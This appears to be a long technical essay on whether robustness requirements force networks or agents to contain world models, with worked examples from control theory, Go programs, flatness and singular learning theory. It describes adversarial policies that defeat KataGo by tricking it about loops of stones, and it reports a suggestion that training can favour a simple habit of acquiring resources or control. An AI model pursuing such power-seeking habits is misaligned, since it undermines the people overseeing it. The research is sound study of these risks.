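The standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. With one parameter per image, the limit is √784, or 28. Bringing it down to 1 takes about 47 million parameters, 784 times as many. (Bubeck and Sellke think the effective number of dimensions is far smaller than the number of pixels, which would bring the requirement down to between one and ten million. They call such comparisons with real networks highly speculative.)

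The proof uses the fact that, in many dimensions, a smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L², so L has to be at least about √(nd/p), which is the law.

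Bubeck and Sellke also describe a function that reaches this limit. It places a smooth bump at each training input, with height equal to that input's label, and the bumps are narrow enough not to overlap. The function is specified by the training inputs and their labels, which are n(d + 1) numbers. So in the cases they consider, a function that stores the training data has as few parameters as any smooth fit can have, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

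The law applies only to functions that fit the noise. Noise has no underlying process to model, so a network can reproduce it only by storing it. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law may not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

Later versions cover more cases. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker limit of √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) includes functions with several outputs and samples that depend on one another. These results also relate smoothness to the number of parameters, but do not show what the parameters encode.

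### Removing brittle features

The best case for this candidate is that robustness may stop a network from relying on brittle features. Yang and colleagues discuss an artificial dataset from Tsipras and others that shows how this could happen. Each example has one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with it.

Suppose a classifier must predict a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Each weak feature is 0.03 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Ordinary training would therefore favour the weak features. But if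 an opponent can change every feature by up to 0.06, it can shift the mean of the weak features' average from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and a classifier that uses the average is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The same change only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses its sign is still right 95 per cent of the time.

Adversarial training would change what the network responds to, arguably for the better. But the network would still use features that small changes cannot reverse, and these need not be causal. The classifier that sorted digits by colour, and failed when the colours were reversed, would pass the adversarial test because changing each pixel by 0.1 does not turn red into green.

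### An opponent who chooses the outcomes

Suppose instead that a courier picks one of ten routes every morning for 10,000 days. Each day, an opponent who knows how the courier chooses, but not that day's random draw, gives each route a cost between 0 and 1. The courier sees all ten costs in the evening. *Regret* here is the courier's total cost minus the total cost of using the best single route every day, chosen with hindsight. This is a weaker meaning than in the earlier theorems.

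The *multiplicative weights* rule keeps this regret low. It starts each of N options with a weight of 1 and picks options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by e^(−ηc), where c is the option's cost and η is a small number. For the courier, η is 0.043, so a day at full cost lowers a route's weight by about 4 per cent. The guarantee follows from comparing the total weight with the weight of the best option.

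1. The weights add up to N at the start. A standard inequality shows that each round multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the expected cost of the courier's choice in that round.
2. After T rounds the total is therefore at most N·e^(−ηC + η²T/8), where C is the courier's total expected cost.
3. The total is also at least as large as the best option's weight, e^(−ηB), where B is that option's total cost.
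4. Taking logarithms gives C − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. With η = √(8·ln N/T) the two terms are equal, and their sum is √((T/2)·ln N).

For ten routes and 10,000 days, the expected regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.01 per day, whatever the opponent does. The courier needs only a running total for each route and makes no forecast.

The guarantee is possible without a model because it compares the rule only with the best single route. Suppose route 1 is free on odd days and costs 1 on even days, route 2 does the reverse, and the others always cost 1. The best single route costs 5,000 in total. The multiplicative weights rule costs about 5,090, which satisfies the guarantee, although anyone who noticed the alternation could travel for free. A classical regulator for an alternating reference has to bring the error to zero, so it contains a model of this pattern, r(t+1) = −r(t).

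Adding "alternate between routes 1 and 2" to the list as an eleventh option would limit the loss under the same rule to at most about 110 over the 10,000 days. But the person who wrote the list would have supplied the model of the opponent, and the courier would only have found out that it worked.

### Worst-case disturbances in control

In *H-infinity control*, a similar opponent may choose any disturbance w whose squares have a finite sum. The controller must keep the sum of the squared errors below γ² times the sum of the squares of w, where the designer wants to make γ small.

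Take a plant whose state is also its error:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

If the controller measures x, the rule u = −1.2·x gives x(t+1) = w(t). The squared errors then have the same sum as the squared disturbances, so γ is 1. No controller can do better, because each disturbance reaches the state before the controller can react. The rule achieves this without any memory of past states. If γ = 2 is acceptable, any rule u = −k·x with k between 0.7 and 1.7 will do, so k need only be roughly 1.2.

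When the controller can measure only part of the state, the standard solution does contain a model of the plant, called an *observer*, which simulates the plant as it runs and uses the measurements to correct itself. An observer is provably sufficient, in that if any controller can beat a given γ, one built around an observer can too. There are also necessary conditions, but they determine only whether the plant allows such a controller and don't specify what the controller must contain.

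A controller can succeed without an observer. For example, if the 1.2 in the plant's equation were 0.5, the plant would meet γ = 2 with the controller switched off. We can still rewrite every successful controller algebraically as an observer with extra dynamics, which in this case would cancel the observer's output. Being able to rewrite a controller this way does not show that an observer is a working part of it.

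H-infinity control does not require a model of the exosystem either. If w is always 1, the rule u = −1.2·x leaves an error of 1 forever, which structural stability would rule out. The opponent in H-infinity control has far more freedom than a classical exosystem, but the designer asks only for a limit on the error, which a controller can meet without an integrator.

### An opponent who chooses the environment or the goal

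When an opponent chooses the environment or goal from a set, a requirement on average performance becomes a requirement on worst-case performance. The theorems of Richens and his colleagues about shifts and goals already limit the agent's failure in every case, so adding such an opponent doesn't change them.

The opponent does matter for the limit on average regret in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Under that limit, the agent in the earlier example could confuse two kinds of history in 6 per cent of cases. An opponent who presented only those cases would raise its regret from 0.02 to about 0.33, so to stay within the limit the agent would have to distinguish the histories almost every time. The opponent removes the allowance for rare failures but adds no new histories or bets to the class.

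Opponents also help find failures that random tests would miss. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a training method that selects pairs of environments and fellow players to challenge an agent, and MADRID, which searches for situations where a trained agent does badly.

### Attacks on Go programs

The best-known failures of this kind are in Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. The attacks usually target KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move.

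*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, though it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large loop of stones, then surrounds the loop while KataGo wrongly evaluates it as safe. Human experts have won using the same strategy.

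An altered photograph keeps its label, but ignoring changes in the input is no defence in Go, where the right move depends on what the opponent has done. To withstand every opponent, a program would have to judge loops of stones correctly. Go therefore seems a good place to look for a robustness condition that forces a network to learn something.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo. In the first, KataGo's developers had added hand-made positions with loops to its training. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers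 against each defended program. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same project, adds a result for KataGo with more search.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
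| After nine rounds | Loop, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against attackers the programs had already faced. After adversarial training, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and the defender in the nine-round experiment lost only a few per cent of games to earlier attackers. With more search, the separately trained attacker's win rate against this defender fell from 81 to 4 per cent, but the final attacker of the series still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Most of the new attacks only changed the size of the loop or the group of stones inside it, and people find all of them about equally easy to handle.

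Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent loops, a feature amateurs easily learn, even though loops decided the game in many training examples. The evidence is mainly the pattern of losses. The networks failed again when the loop changed shape, which should not have happened if they had a general way to judge loops, so they had probably learned something closer to a list of dangerous positions. In this respect they resemble the nearest-neighbour rule, which is safe only near its stored examples.

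In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied what the networks could recognise by training a convolutional network and a hybrid with some transformer layers on the same million human games. Both networks also predicted which player would own each point at the end. In 24 games with loops, the mean squared error of these predictions was 1.07 for the hybrid and 2.58 for the convolutional network. Starting from positions in those games, the original attacker beat the convolutional network 70 per cent of the time and the hybrid 24 per cent.

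Ju and colleagues then froze both networks and trained a small add-on for each to predict whether a group could escape a *ladder*, a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board. The add-on was right 80 per cent of the time with the hybrid and 59 per cent with the convolutional network. The hybrid therefore stored more information about distant parts of the board, but this test does not show that it used that information to choose moves.

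The improvement came from the network's architecture, not from adversarial training. Ju and colleagues did not report results against an attacker retrained to beat the hybrid, and such an attacker could do much better. Against Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer, the original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games when the network used 512 visits, while a retrained attacker won 78 per cent when the network used 128 times as much search.

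None of these programs is robust to every opponent, so the experiments cannot show what a fully robust program would contain. Such a program is possible in principle because Go is a finite game and some strategy does as well as possible against all opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

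KataGo fails despite having a world model in the usual sense. Its search applies the exact rules of Go, so it can predict perfectly how the board will change after any series of moves, and it uses these predictions whenever it plays. Searching further ahead helps, but the network still has to evaluate the positions where the search stops, and it can be badly wrong about loops. The nearest-neighbour classifier is the reverse case, since it is robust to small changes without a model of where its images come from.

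## Perturbations of the network's own weights

Robustness to weight perturbations requires a network to keep working when its weights change slightly and its input stays the same. Of all the candidates, this condition looks most like structural stability because both concern small changes in parameters, but a network's weights belong to the controller, while structural stability varies the parameters of the plant.

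Suppose that the integrator u(t+1) = u(t) + 0.25·e(t) leaks one per cent of its stored value at every step:

u(t+1) = 0.99·u(t) + 0.25·e(t).

It now settles where 0.01·u = 0.25·e, or u = 25·e. With a gain of 2 and a reference of 10, the output is 50·e, so e = 10 − 50·e and the remaining error is 10/51, or about 0.2. Proportional feedback of strength 25 would leave the same error. A leak of 0.1% would leave an error of 0.02, and the error vanishes only if the leak is exactly zero.

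At a gain of 2, the error still goes to zero if the other coefficient is any number between 0 and 1 instead of 0.25. Only the coefficient that serves as the internal model has to be exactly 1.

Living cells have this problem too. A cell can store an accumulated error as a quantity of some molecule, but growth dilutes that molecule, so the memory leaks and the cell no longer adapts perfectly. *Realizing ‘integral control’ in living cells* explains this and proposes designs that perform almost as well despite dilution. In the example above, raising 0.25 to 0.5 would roughly halve the remaining error, because the error depends on the strength of the correction relative to the leak.

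The leaky integrator still contains an exact model, but of an exosystem whose reference shrinks by one per cent at every step. It would follow that reference perfectly after a few steps, while the original integrator's output would stay about 2 per cent too high. Changing the controller's rule therefore creates the same mismatch as changing the exosystem's rule.

### Which parts of a controller may vary

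The classical synthesis results allow small changes in the controller as well as the plant, but only of specified types, and the copy of the exosystem stays the same. Davison (1976), in *The robust control of a servomechanism problem for linear time-invariant multivariable systems*, proves that every robust controller consists of a servocompensator, whose dynamics depend on the reference and disturbance signals, and a stabilising compensator, whose only purpose is to keep the loop stable. The stabilising compensator can vary somewhat, like the 0.25 in the integrator, but the servocompensator has to match the signals.

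The necessity proofs don't require the controller to vary, and Wonham's richness assumption concerns only the exosystem's state and the plant. His controller parameter shifts the controller's state but does not change its update rule.

If exact regulation also had to survive every small change in the controller's rule, no controller that copes with a range of gains could achieve it. Such a controller has to hold certain values while the error is zero, and the slightest leak makes those values decay.

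Allowing some error would make the condition achievable, but the condition might then favor controllers without an internal model. The fixed input u = 5 contains no model, and a 1% change in its one coefficient puts the output off target by 0.1. The same percentage change in the integrator's stored value at each step leaves an error twice as large.

### Robust controllers that are fragile

A controller can tolerate large changes in the plant yet lose stability after tiny changes in its own coefficients. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, showed by examples that standard methods of robust and optimal design, including H-infinity control, can produce such controllers. In one example, the controller was designed to keep the loop stable if the plant's gain rose by a factor of up to 3.5. By Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, it tolerated a change of only about 0.00002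 per cent in its coefficients.

In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Makila objected that the problem was well known, that the examples were poorly chosen and that a different design criterion would easily fix them. In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio (2007) also criticised the fragility measure, which divides the size of the smallest change that destabilises the loop by the size of the whole list of coefficients. This is misleading when the coefficients differ greatly in size. In a controller for an electromagnetic suspension, one coefficient is about 1,500 and another about 8 × 10¹⁷. The smallest destabilising change altered the first by 80 per cent, but was only about one part in 10¹⁵ of the size of the whole list.

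Moreira and Basilio instead asked how large a percentage change the loop could tolerate if every coefficient might change by that much at once. The suspension controller tolerated 6.58 per cent, so it was not fragile after all. The controller designed for large increases in gain tolerated 0.0377 per cent, which is about 1,800 times the original figure but still very little. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (2025) gives exact conditions under which a controller computed from measured data is extremely fragile, or completely immune, to changes in its gains.

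### Flat and sharp minima

A network's *loss* measures how badly it does on the training data. Suppose that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and someone then adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. For a small change ε in the weights, the loss rises by about ½·εᵀHε, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The noise in one weight is unrelated to the noise in any other, so the terms that involve two different weights average to zero. The expected rise is therefore about

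½σ²·tr(H),

where the trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. A minimum is *flat* if this rise is small and *sharp* if it is large.

Many researchers expect networks at flat minima to do better on new data. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the argument for this to the 1990s. The weights at a flat minimum need less precision, so the network takes less information to describe, and networks with simpler descriptions should generalise better.

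*Sharpness-aware minimisation* trains for flatness directly. It looks for weights w that minimise the highest loss within a small distance ρ:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε).

At each step, the method moves the weights by ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that adversarial training has the same form, except that it applies the worst-case change to the input instead of the weights.

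Flatness can also protect an agent against some changes outside the network. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts Lee and Yoon's proof of this for agents that compute an action and add a fixed amount of random noise to it. A small change ε in the weights changes the computed action by about J·ε, where J contains the action's sensitivity to each weight. If J has full row rank, any small change in the action can be produced by some small change in the weights. So if no small change in the weights reduces the reward much, no sufficiently small change in the action does either.

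A motor that responds one per cent too strongly has the same effect as a slightly larger action, so this result covers some changes in the plant. But the result doesn't require a model. When the gain rises from 2 to 2.02, the fixed input of 5 produces an output of 10.1 instead of 10, which is also a small loss of performance.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies sharpness-aware training to language models that learn from automatically checkable answers. It reports that this method counteracts the models' tendency to concentrate on a narrower set of answers as they train. This is evidence of a useful change in behaviour, which a network might achieve with or without a world model.

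### The rescaling objection

A network with two weights shows why flatness is a poor guide to what a network contains. Let f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, and suppose the network must return its input unchanged. If the average of x² is 1, the mean squared error is (w₂w₁ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₂w₁ = 1. Adding independent zero-mean noise of variance σ² to each weight raises the expected error by about σ²(w₁² + w₂²).

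| w₁ | w₂ | Function | Expected rise in loss for σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | f(x) = x | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.1 | f(x) = x | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | f(x) = x | 1 |

All three networks give the same output for every input, but with noise the last performs as badly as a network that always outputs zero.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, prove this for networks with rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's function unchanged. For any minimum with nonzero curvature in at least one direction, a suitable α makes the largest curvature arbitrarily large. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) finds the same effect in networks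 without such units, where making one layer's weights small enough can make the sharpness arbitrarily large.

Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant does not help, because that volume can be infinite. The curve w₂w₁ = 1, for example, extends to infinity, and so does the strip of good weights around it. Dinh and colleagues show that every minimum of a network with one hidden layer is infinitely flat by this measure, provided neither layer's weights are all zero.

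Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure had a similar problem, since it also depended on the scale of the coefficients. Researchers have tried to correct for scale in networks, but according to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, other kinds of rescaling could still change the corrected measures.

If we instead judged each function by its flattest version, which here has w₁ = w₂ = 1, the flattest function would be the one that always returns zero. For a network that returns a·x with a positive, the trace at the flattest version is 4a, which shrinks to zero as a does.

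### Constant policies and stored tables

Constant policies are easy to make robust to weight noise. Suppose the courier robot's network scores the ferry 5 points above the van, regardless of the morning notice about the van. Slight noise in the weights would almost never reverse the order, even though the scores reflect no information about either vehicle. Only a performance requirement can exclude this policy, and only if the ferry is sometimes the wrong choice.

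A stored table can also perform well and tolerate noise. The robot with nine entries could store each entry in 100 separate weights, all +1 for "van" or all −1 for "ferry", and choose by the sign of their average. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the weights, would shift each average by only about 0.1, so the robot would almost never change a choice.

The robot that stores the ferry's reliability as 0.65 is more delicate. Its choices stay the same only while the stored number is between 0.6 and 0.7. With a single copy of the number, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would change at least one choice about 60 per cent of the time. The same noise would practically never affect a table, even one with a single weight of +1 or −1 per entry. (Storing the number as 65 and dividing by 100 would protect the robot, but that is the rescaling objection again.)

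Even at a fixed scale, flatness does not distinguish a lookup table from a shared quantity. Suppose the right answer to each of 1,000 questions is 0.65. One network stores a separate answer to each question, and another stores the number once and uses it for all of them. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to the stored numbers raises the mean squared error by σ² on average in both networks. The trace of the Hessian is also 2 in both, because the table has 1,000 curvatures of 0.002 each and the shared number has a single curvature of 2.

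Each entry in the table looks a thousand times flatter than the shared number because it matters for only one question. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports a similar pattern in trained networks. Earlier work had associated memorised examples with sharp directions in weight space, and generalisation with flat ones. The paper confirms that individual memorised examples have sharp directions, but these differ from one example to the next. Averaged over many examples, the directions involved in memorisation are flatter than those involved in generalisation, which have moderate curvature for all the examples.

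Removing the flat directions from language models impaired their recitation of memorised text, their arithmetic and their recall of facts. Other abilities survived, and some improved. This suggests that flat directions in these models were, if anything, a sign of stored material.

### What singular learning theory adds

Statistician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* uses a measure that does distinguish the table from the shared number. It is based on the set of weights near a minimum whose loss is within a small amount ε of the loss at that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. If the loss rises quadratically in d directions and stays constant in all the others, λ is d/2.

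In the two-weight network, the good weights form a strip around the curve w₂w₁ = 1, and the strip's width is proportional to √ε. Rescaling multiplies the width by a constant but does not change the exponent, so λ is ½ at every point on the curve, including (100, 0.01). The rescaling objection to flatness therefore does not apply to λ.

For the 1,000 questions, λ is 500 for the table and ½ for the shared number. If an answer is stored as the average of 100 weights, the loss depends only on that average, so the 100 weights together still contribute ½ to λ. A low λ means the loss depends on few independent quantities, however many weights store them.

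*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimated λ for Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that it correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed in practice, for example by rounding their weights. The paper also proves that λ appears in the length of an efficient code for such models, which adapts the old argument about short descriptions to networks.

The theory's prediction about learning concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it with data. After n observations, the learner favours regions of weights where

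n·L + λ·log n

is low, with L the average loss and log the natural logarithm. If two solutions have the same loss, the learner favours the one with the lower λ. If the more complex solution has a lower loss, it eventually wins, because n grows faster than log n.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the result to agents that learn from rewards, with regret in place of loss and episodes in place of observations. They trained networks to move a mouse to cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in a large minority of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Training typically passed through three stages, with a sudden drop in regret and a rise in λ between them. These are the average estimates over 25 networks.

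| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left with equal chances, wherever it and the cheese are | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The first policy ignores its observations and has the lowest λ. If the second policy's regret were lower by 0.1, for example, the idealised learner would still favour the constant policy for about 8,900 episodes before switching to the second. A preference for low λ therefore doesn't protect against the shutter-like solutions that structural stability excludes, so something else has to make them fail.

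### Favoured and forced

Varied tasks can do that, and the combination is the best case for this candidate. If the tasks are varied enough, a constant policy has high regret, and a table needs more entries for every new kind of task. Suppose the courier's questions have different answers, such as the ferry's chance of running two or three days in a row, but all the answers follow from the ferry's reliability. A network that computes them needs extra weights, which might bring its λ to 10. A table has a λ of 4.5 for nine questions, which makes it the simpler solution, but a λ of 500 for 1,000 questions, where the learner would strongly favour the network that computes.

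This preference could also apply to the agent's internal workings, where the theorems about policies cannot distinguish the two courier robots. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show that two algorithms that make identical predictions can differ in the geometry around their parameters, so a Bayesian learner favours one over the other. Their proof applies to noisy versions of the codes for Turing machines (an abstract kind of computer), not to neural networks. In the cheese experiment, the estimated λ gradually fell during the third stage while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that training was moving towards simpler representations of the same policy.

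Still, a learner can favour one solution without ruling out the others. Under the control theorem's assumptions, a regulator without an internal model fails for some plant in the class. A table with 1,000 correct entries, however, answers all 1,000 questions correctly. The learner only gives it less probability, by an amount that depends on the data and on how the network represents its solutions. We can therefore infer that a structurally stable regulator contains a model, but we can't infer the same about a particular network from its success.

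The favoured policy may not be the one that performs best. By the formula, a simpler policy is favoured if its advantage in λ exceeds n/log n times its disadvantage in regret. Elliott and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in many different environments, all easy to recognise. The best policy would identify each environment and act accordingly, but acquiring resources or control might help in most of them and be simpler to represent than many tailored policies. The learner could then prefer this general habit despite its higher regret, so variety in training can favour a shared shortcut as well as a shared model.

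Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss from one set of weights to the next, whereas the idealised Bayesian learner weighs all sets of weights at once. Elliott and colleagues describe the relation between the two as an open challenge. Their extension of the theory also assumes, in effect, that no episode can turn out better than the optimal policy's average from the same start, which usually means the environment must have no randomness. The sudden drops in regret and rises in λ match the theory's predictions, but the three policies differ in what they do, so comparing them does not test whether training favours a model over a table. That test would require comparing λ for networks that make the same choices by different means.

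## Open-ended environments

In an open-ended environment, new situations and tasks keep arriving, so no stored list of answers stays sufficient. For example, a table with 1,000 correct entries contains no answer to a question outside those entries.

The intuition behind this condition comes from comparing look-up tables with agents that model their surroundings. A look-up table gets its whole policy during training, so in an unfamiliar situation it can only repeat the response that worked in the most similar stored situation. This works as long as similar situations call for similar actions and the table contains something similar. A modelling agent works out what situation it is in and chooses an action to suit it. If an environment keeps producing situations unlike any in the table, the table will keep failing, and only systems that model their surroundings should succeed.

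The integrator is a third option. It removes the error at every gain between 0 and 8, which is an infinite number of plants, without storing an answer for each gain or estimating the gain. So the kind of novelty the environment produces matters.

### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or game-playing policies. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts the T-th, a later one, with expected error ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two requirements.

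- *Novelty*: for any t and any T > t, there is a still later artifact T′ that is harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- *Learnability*: seeing more artifacts always helps, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television that shows random noise is not open-ended, because nothing about it is new once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary channels stays novel but is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

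A system can meet both requirements without demanding much of its observer. Suppose that a machine prints a number every day by adding one random digit to the previous day's number, such as 7, then 73, then 738. After t days, an observer knows the first t digits of number T and has to guess the other T − t, each with a 90 per cent chance of being wrong. If the error is the number of wrong digits, then

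ℓ(t, T) = 0.9·(T − t),

which rises with T and falls with t. The machine is therefore open-ended, yet an observer who keeps only a copy of the latest number predicts as well as anyone can.

The definition also concerns an observer's predictions, not an agent's performance. If we treated the agent as the observer, learnability would require the agent's predictions to improve, so we would be assuming a predictive model instead of showing that one is necessary.

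Work on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, often uses a different definition. According to *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), learning is open-ended if the developers know only the set of possible environments, and the distribution of environments that the agent will face is unknown or doesn't exist.

### Choosing environments by regret

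*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) starts from an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, start and goal in a maze. When a generator sets these parameters at random, the walls rarely form anything like a maze. A generator trained to minimize the agent's score learns to put the goal out of reach.

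Their method, PAIRED, trains the generator together with two agents. The protagonist is the agent the developers want to improve, and the antagonist tries the same mazes. The antagonist's score minus the protagonist's is an estimate of the protagonist's regret. The generator and the antagonist receive more reward when this difference is large, and the protagonist receives more when it is small.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Difference |
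|---|---|---|---|
| Goal out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fairly hard | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Very hard | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The generator gains nothing from impossible mazes. It gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, because faster solutions score higher. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to find harder mazes.

Dennis and colleagues prove what happens if this contest settles into an equilibrium in which the generator and the antagonist together respond to the protagonist as well as possible. The protagonist's policy π then achieves

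min over π of max over θ of [ best score in θ − score of π in θ ],

where θ stands for the generator's parameters. So no other policy has a lower worst-case regret over the generator's environments. Training may not reach this equilibrium, however. In two difficult hand-designed mazes, the protagonist reached the goal in 40 and 18 per cent of trials. Agents trained against the score-minimising generator managed 10 and 0 per cent, and agents trained on random layouts never succeeded.

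The regret estimate can also be wrong because, in practice, PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. If success depended on a coin toss, the best of several attempts would almost always succeed, while the average success rate would be about one half. The generator could then earn a high score from a task at which no agent can improve.

### Open-ended systems in 2025 and 2026

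Many newer generators also adapt to the agent. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) calls this closed-loop generation, and uses "open-loop" for generation that ignores how the agent performs. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), the environments are executable programs. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), describes DreamGym, a system that favours tasks whose outcome is most uncertain. A task that the agent solves half the time has an uncertainty of 1 bit, compared with 0.29 bits for one that it solves 95 per cent of the time.

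Hand-made parameters eventually limit such systems. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that trained in a simulator with 25 billion possible tasks. After about a month, its new abilities began to level off because both the tasks and the size of the network were limited.

Neural network generators may offer more variety. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind system that simulates interactive worlds in real time, with sound and human movement. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to some of Google's subscribers in November. Google calls Genie 4 a world model, but it is the environment for an agent that trains in it.

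*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent tested in worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent is based on Google's Gemini language model, sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It had trained on research simulators and video games, but could also find its way to landmarks in Genie 3's photorealistic worlds. In Minecraft, which it had not trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

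These results show that SIMA 2 does more than look up stored responses to particular games, but an agent can succeed in a new world without a model of that world. For example, it can use error feedback to reach a visible landmark, turning until the landmark is in the middle of the screen and then walking forward. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 could also draw on what Gemini had learned about the game from other data.

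SIMA 2 can continue to learn in a new world without human demonstrations. Gemini sets a task and estimates a reward, and the agent trains on the experience it collects (Google DeepMind, 2025). The SIMA Team describe these as initial steps. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the agent still struggled with long-term planning and had limited memory.

### Too many goals for a table

The argument against look-up tables is clearer with numbers. The test environment in *General agents contain world models* has 20 states and 5 actions, which makes 100 state-action pairs. Each pair can lead to at most 20 states, so a complete model needs at most 2,000 transition probabilities, or about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each.

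Some goals consist of ten steps, each of which names a state to reach and an action to take there. There are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ such goals. A table with one byte for each would fill a hundred million one-terabyte disks, and it would hold only the first action from a single starting state. Any agent that can achieve all these goals must therefore compress the answers.

But compression does not require a model. Suppose the agent has no deadline for any step but should finish as soon as possible. It then only needs to know which action leads most quickly from its current state to the next state on the list. Each step ends in a definite state with a definite action, so the route the agent took to get there does not affect later steps. A table of directions with 20 × 20 = 400 entries, none of them probabilities, is therefore enough to achieve all 10²⁰ goals in the shortest average time.

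The either-or goals in the recovery theorem do reveal probabilities, but the proof needs so few of these goals that a table could store the answers. Even a test with 50 attempts has only about 100,000 questions, and the answers would fit into about 100 kilobytes at one byte each.

An argument that an agent has a model of its environment must show both that its policy determines the transition probabilities and that the policy cannot be a list of separate answers. Both hold if the agent does well on the theorem's own goals and on all of the roughly 5 × 10³⁹ either-or choices between two ten-step sequences. The agent must then compute its choices from a much smaller set of quantities, though these need not be the probabilities themselves. This argument depends on the number and kind of goals rather than on open-endedness, since the environment has only 20 states and never changes.

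### When anything can happen

To prove that open-endedness requires a model, one has to specify which environments the agent must cope with. Saying that new situations keep arriving does not specify them. If the set includes every possible environment, no agent can achieve a useful bound on regret.

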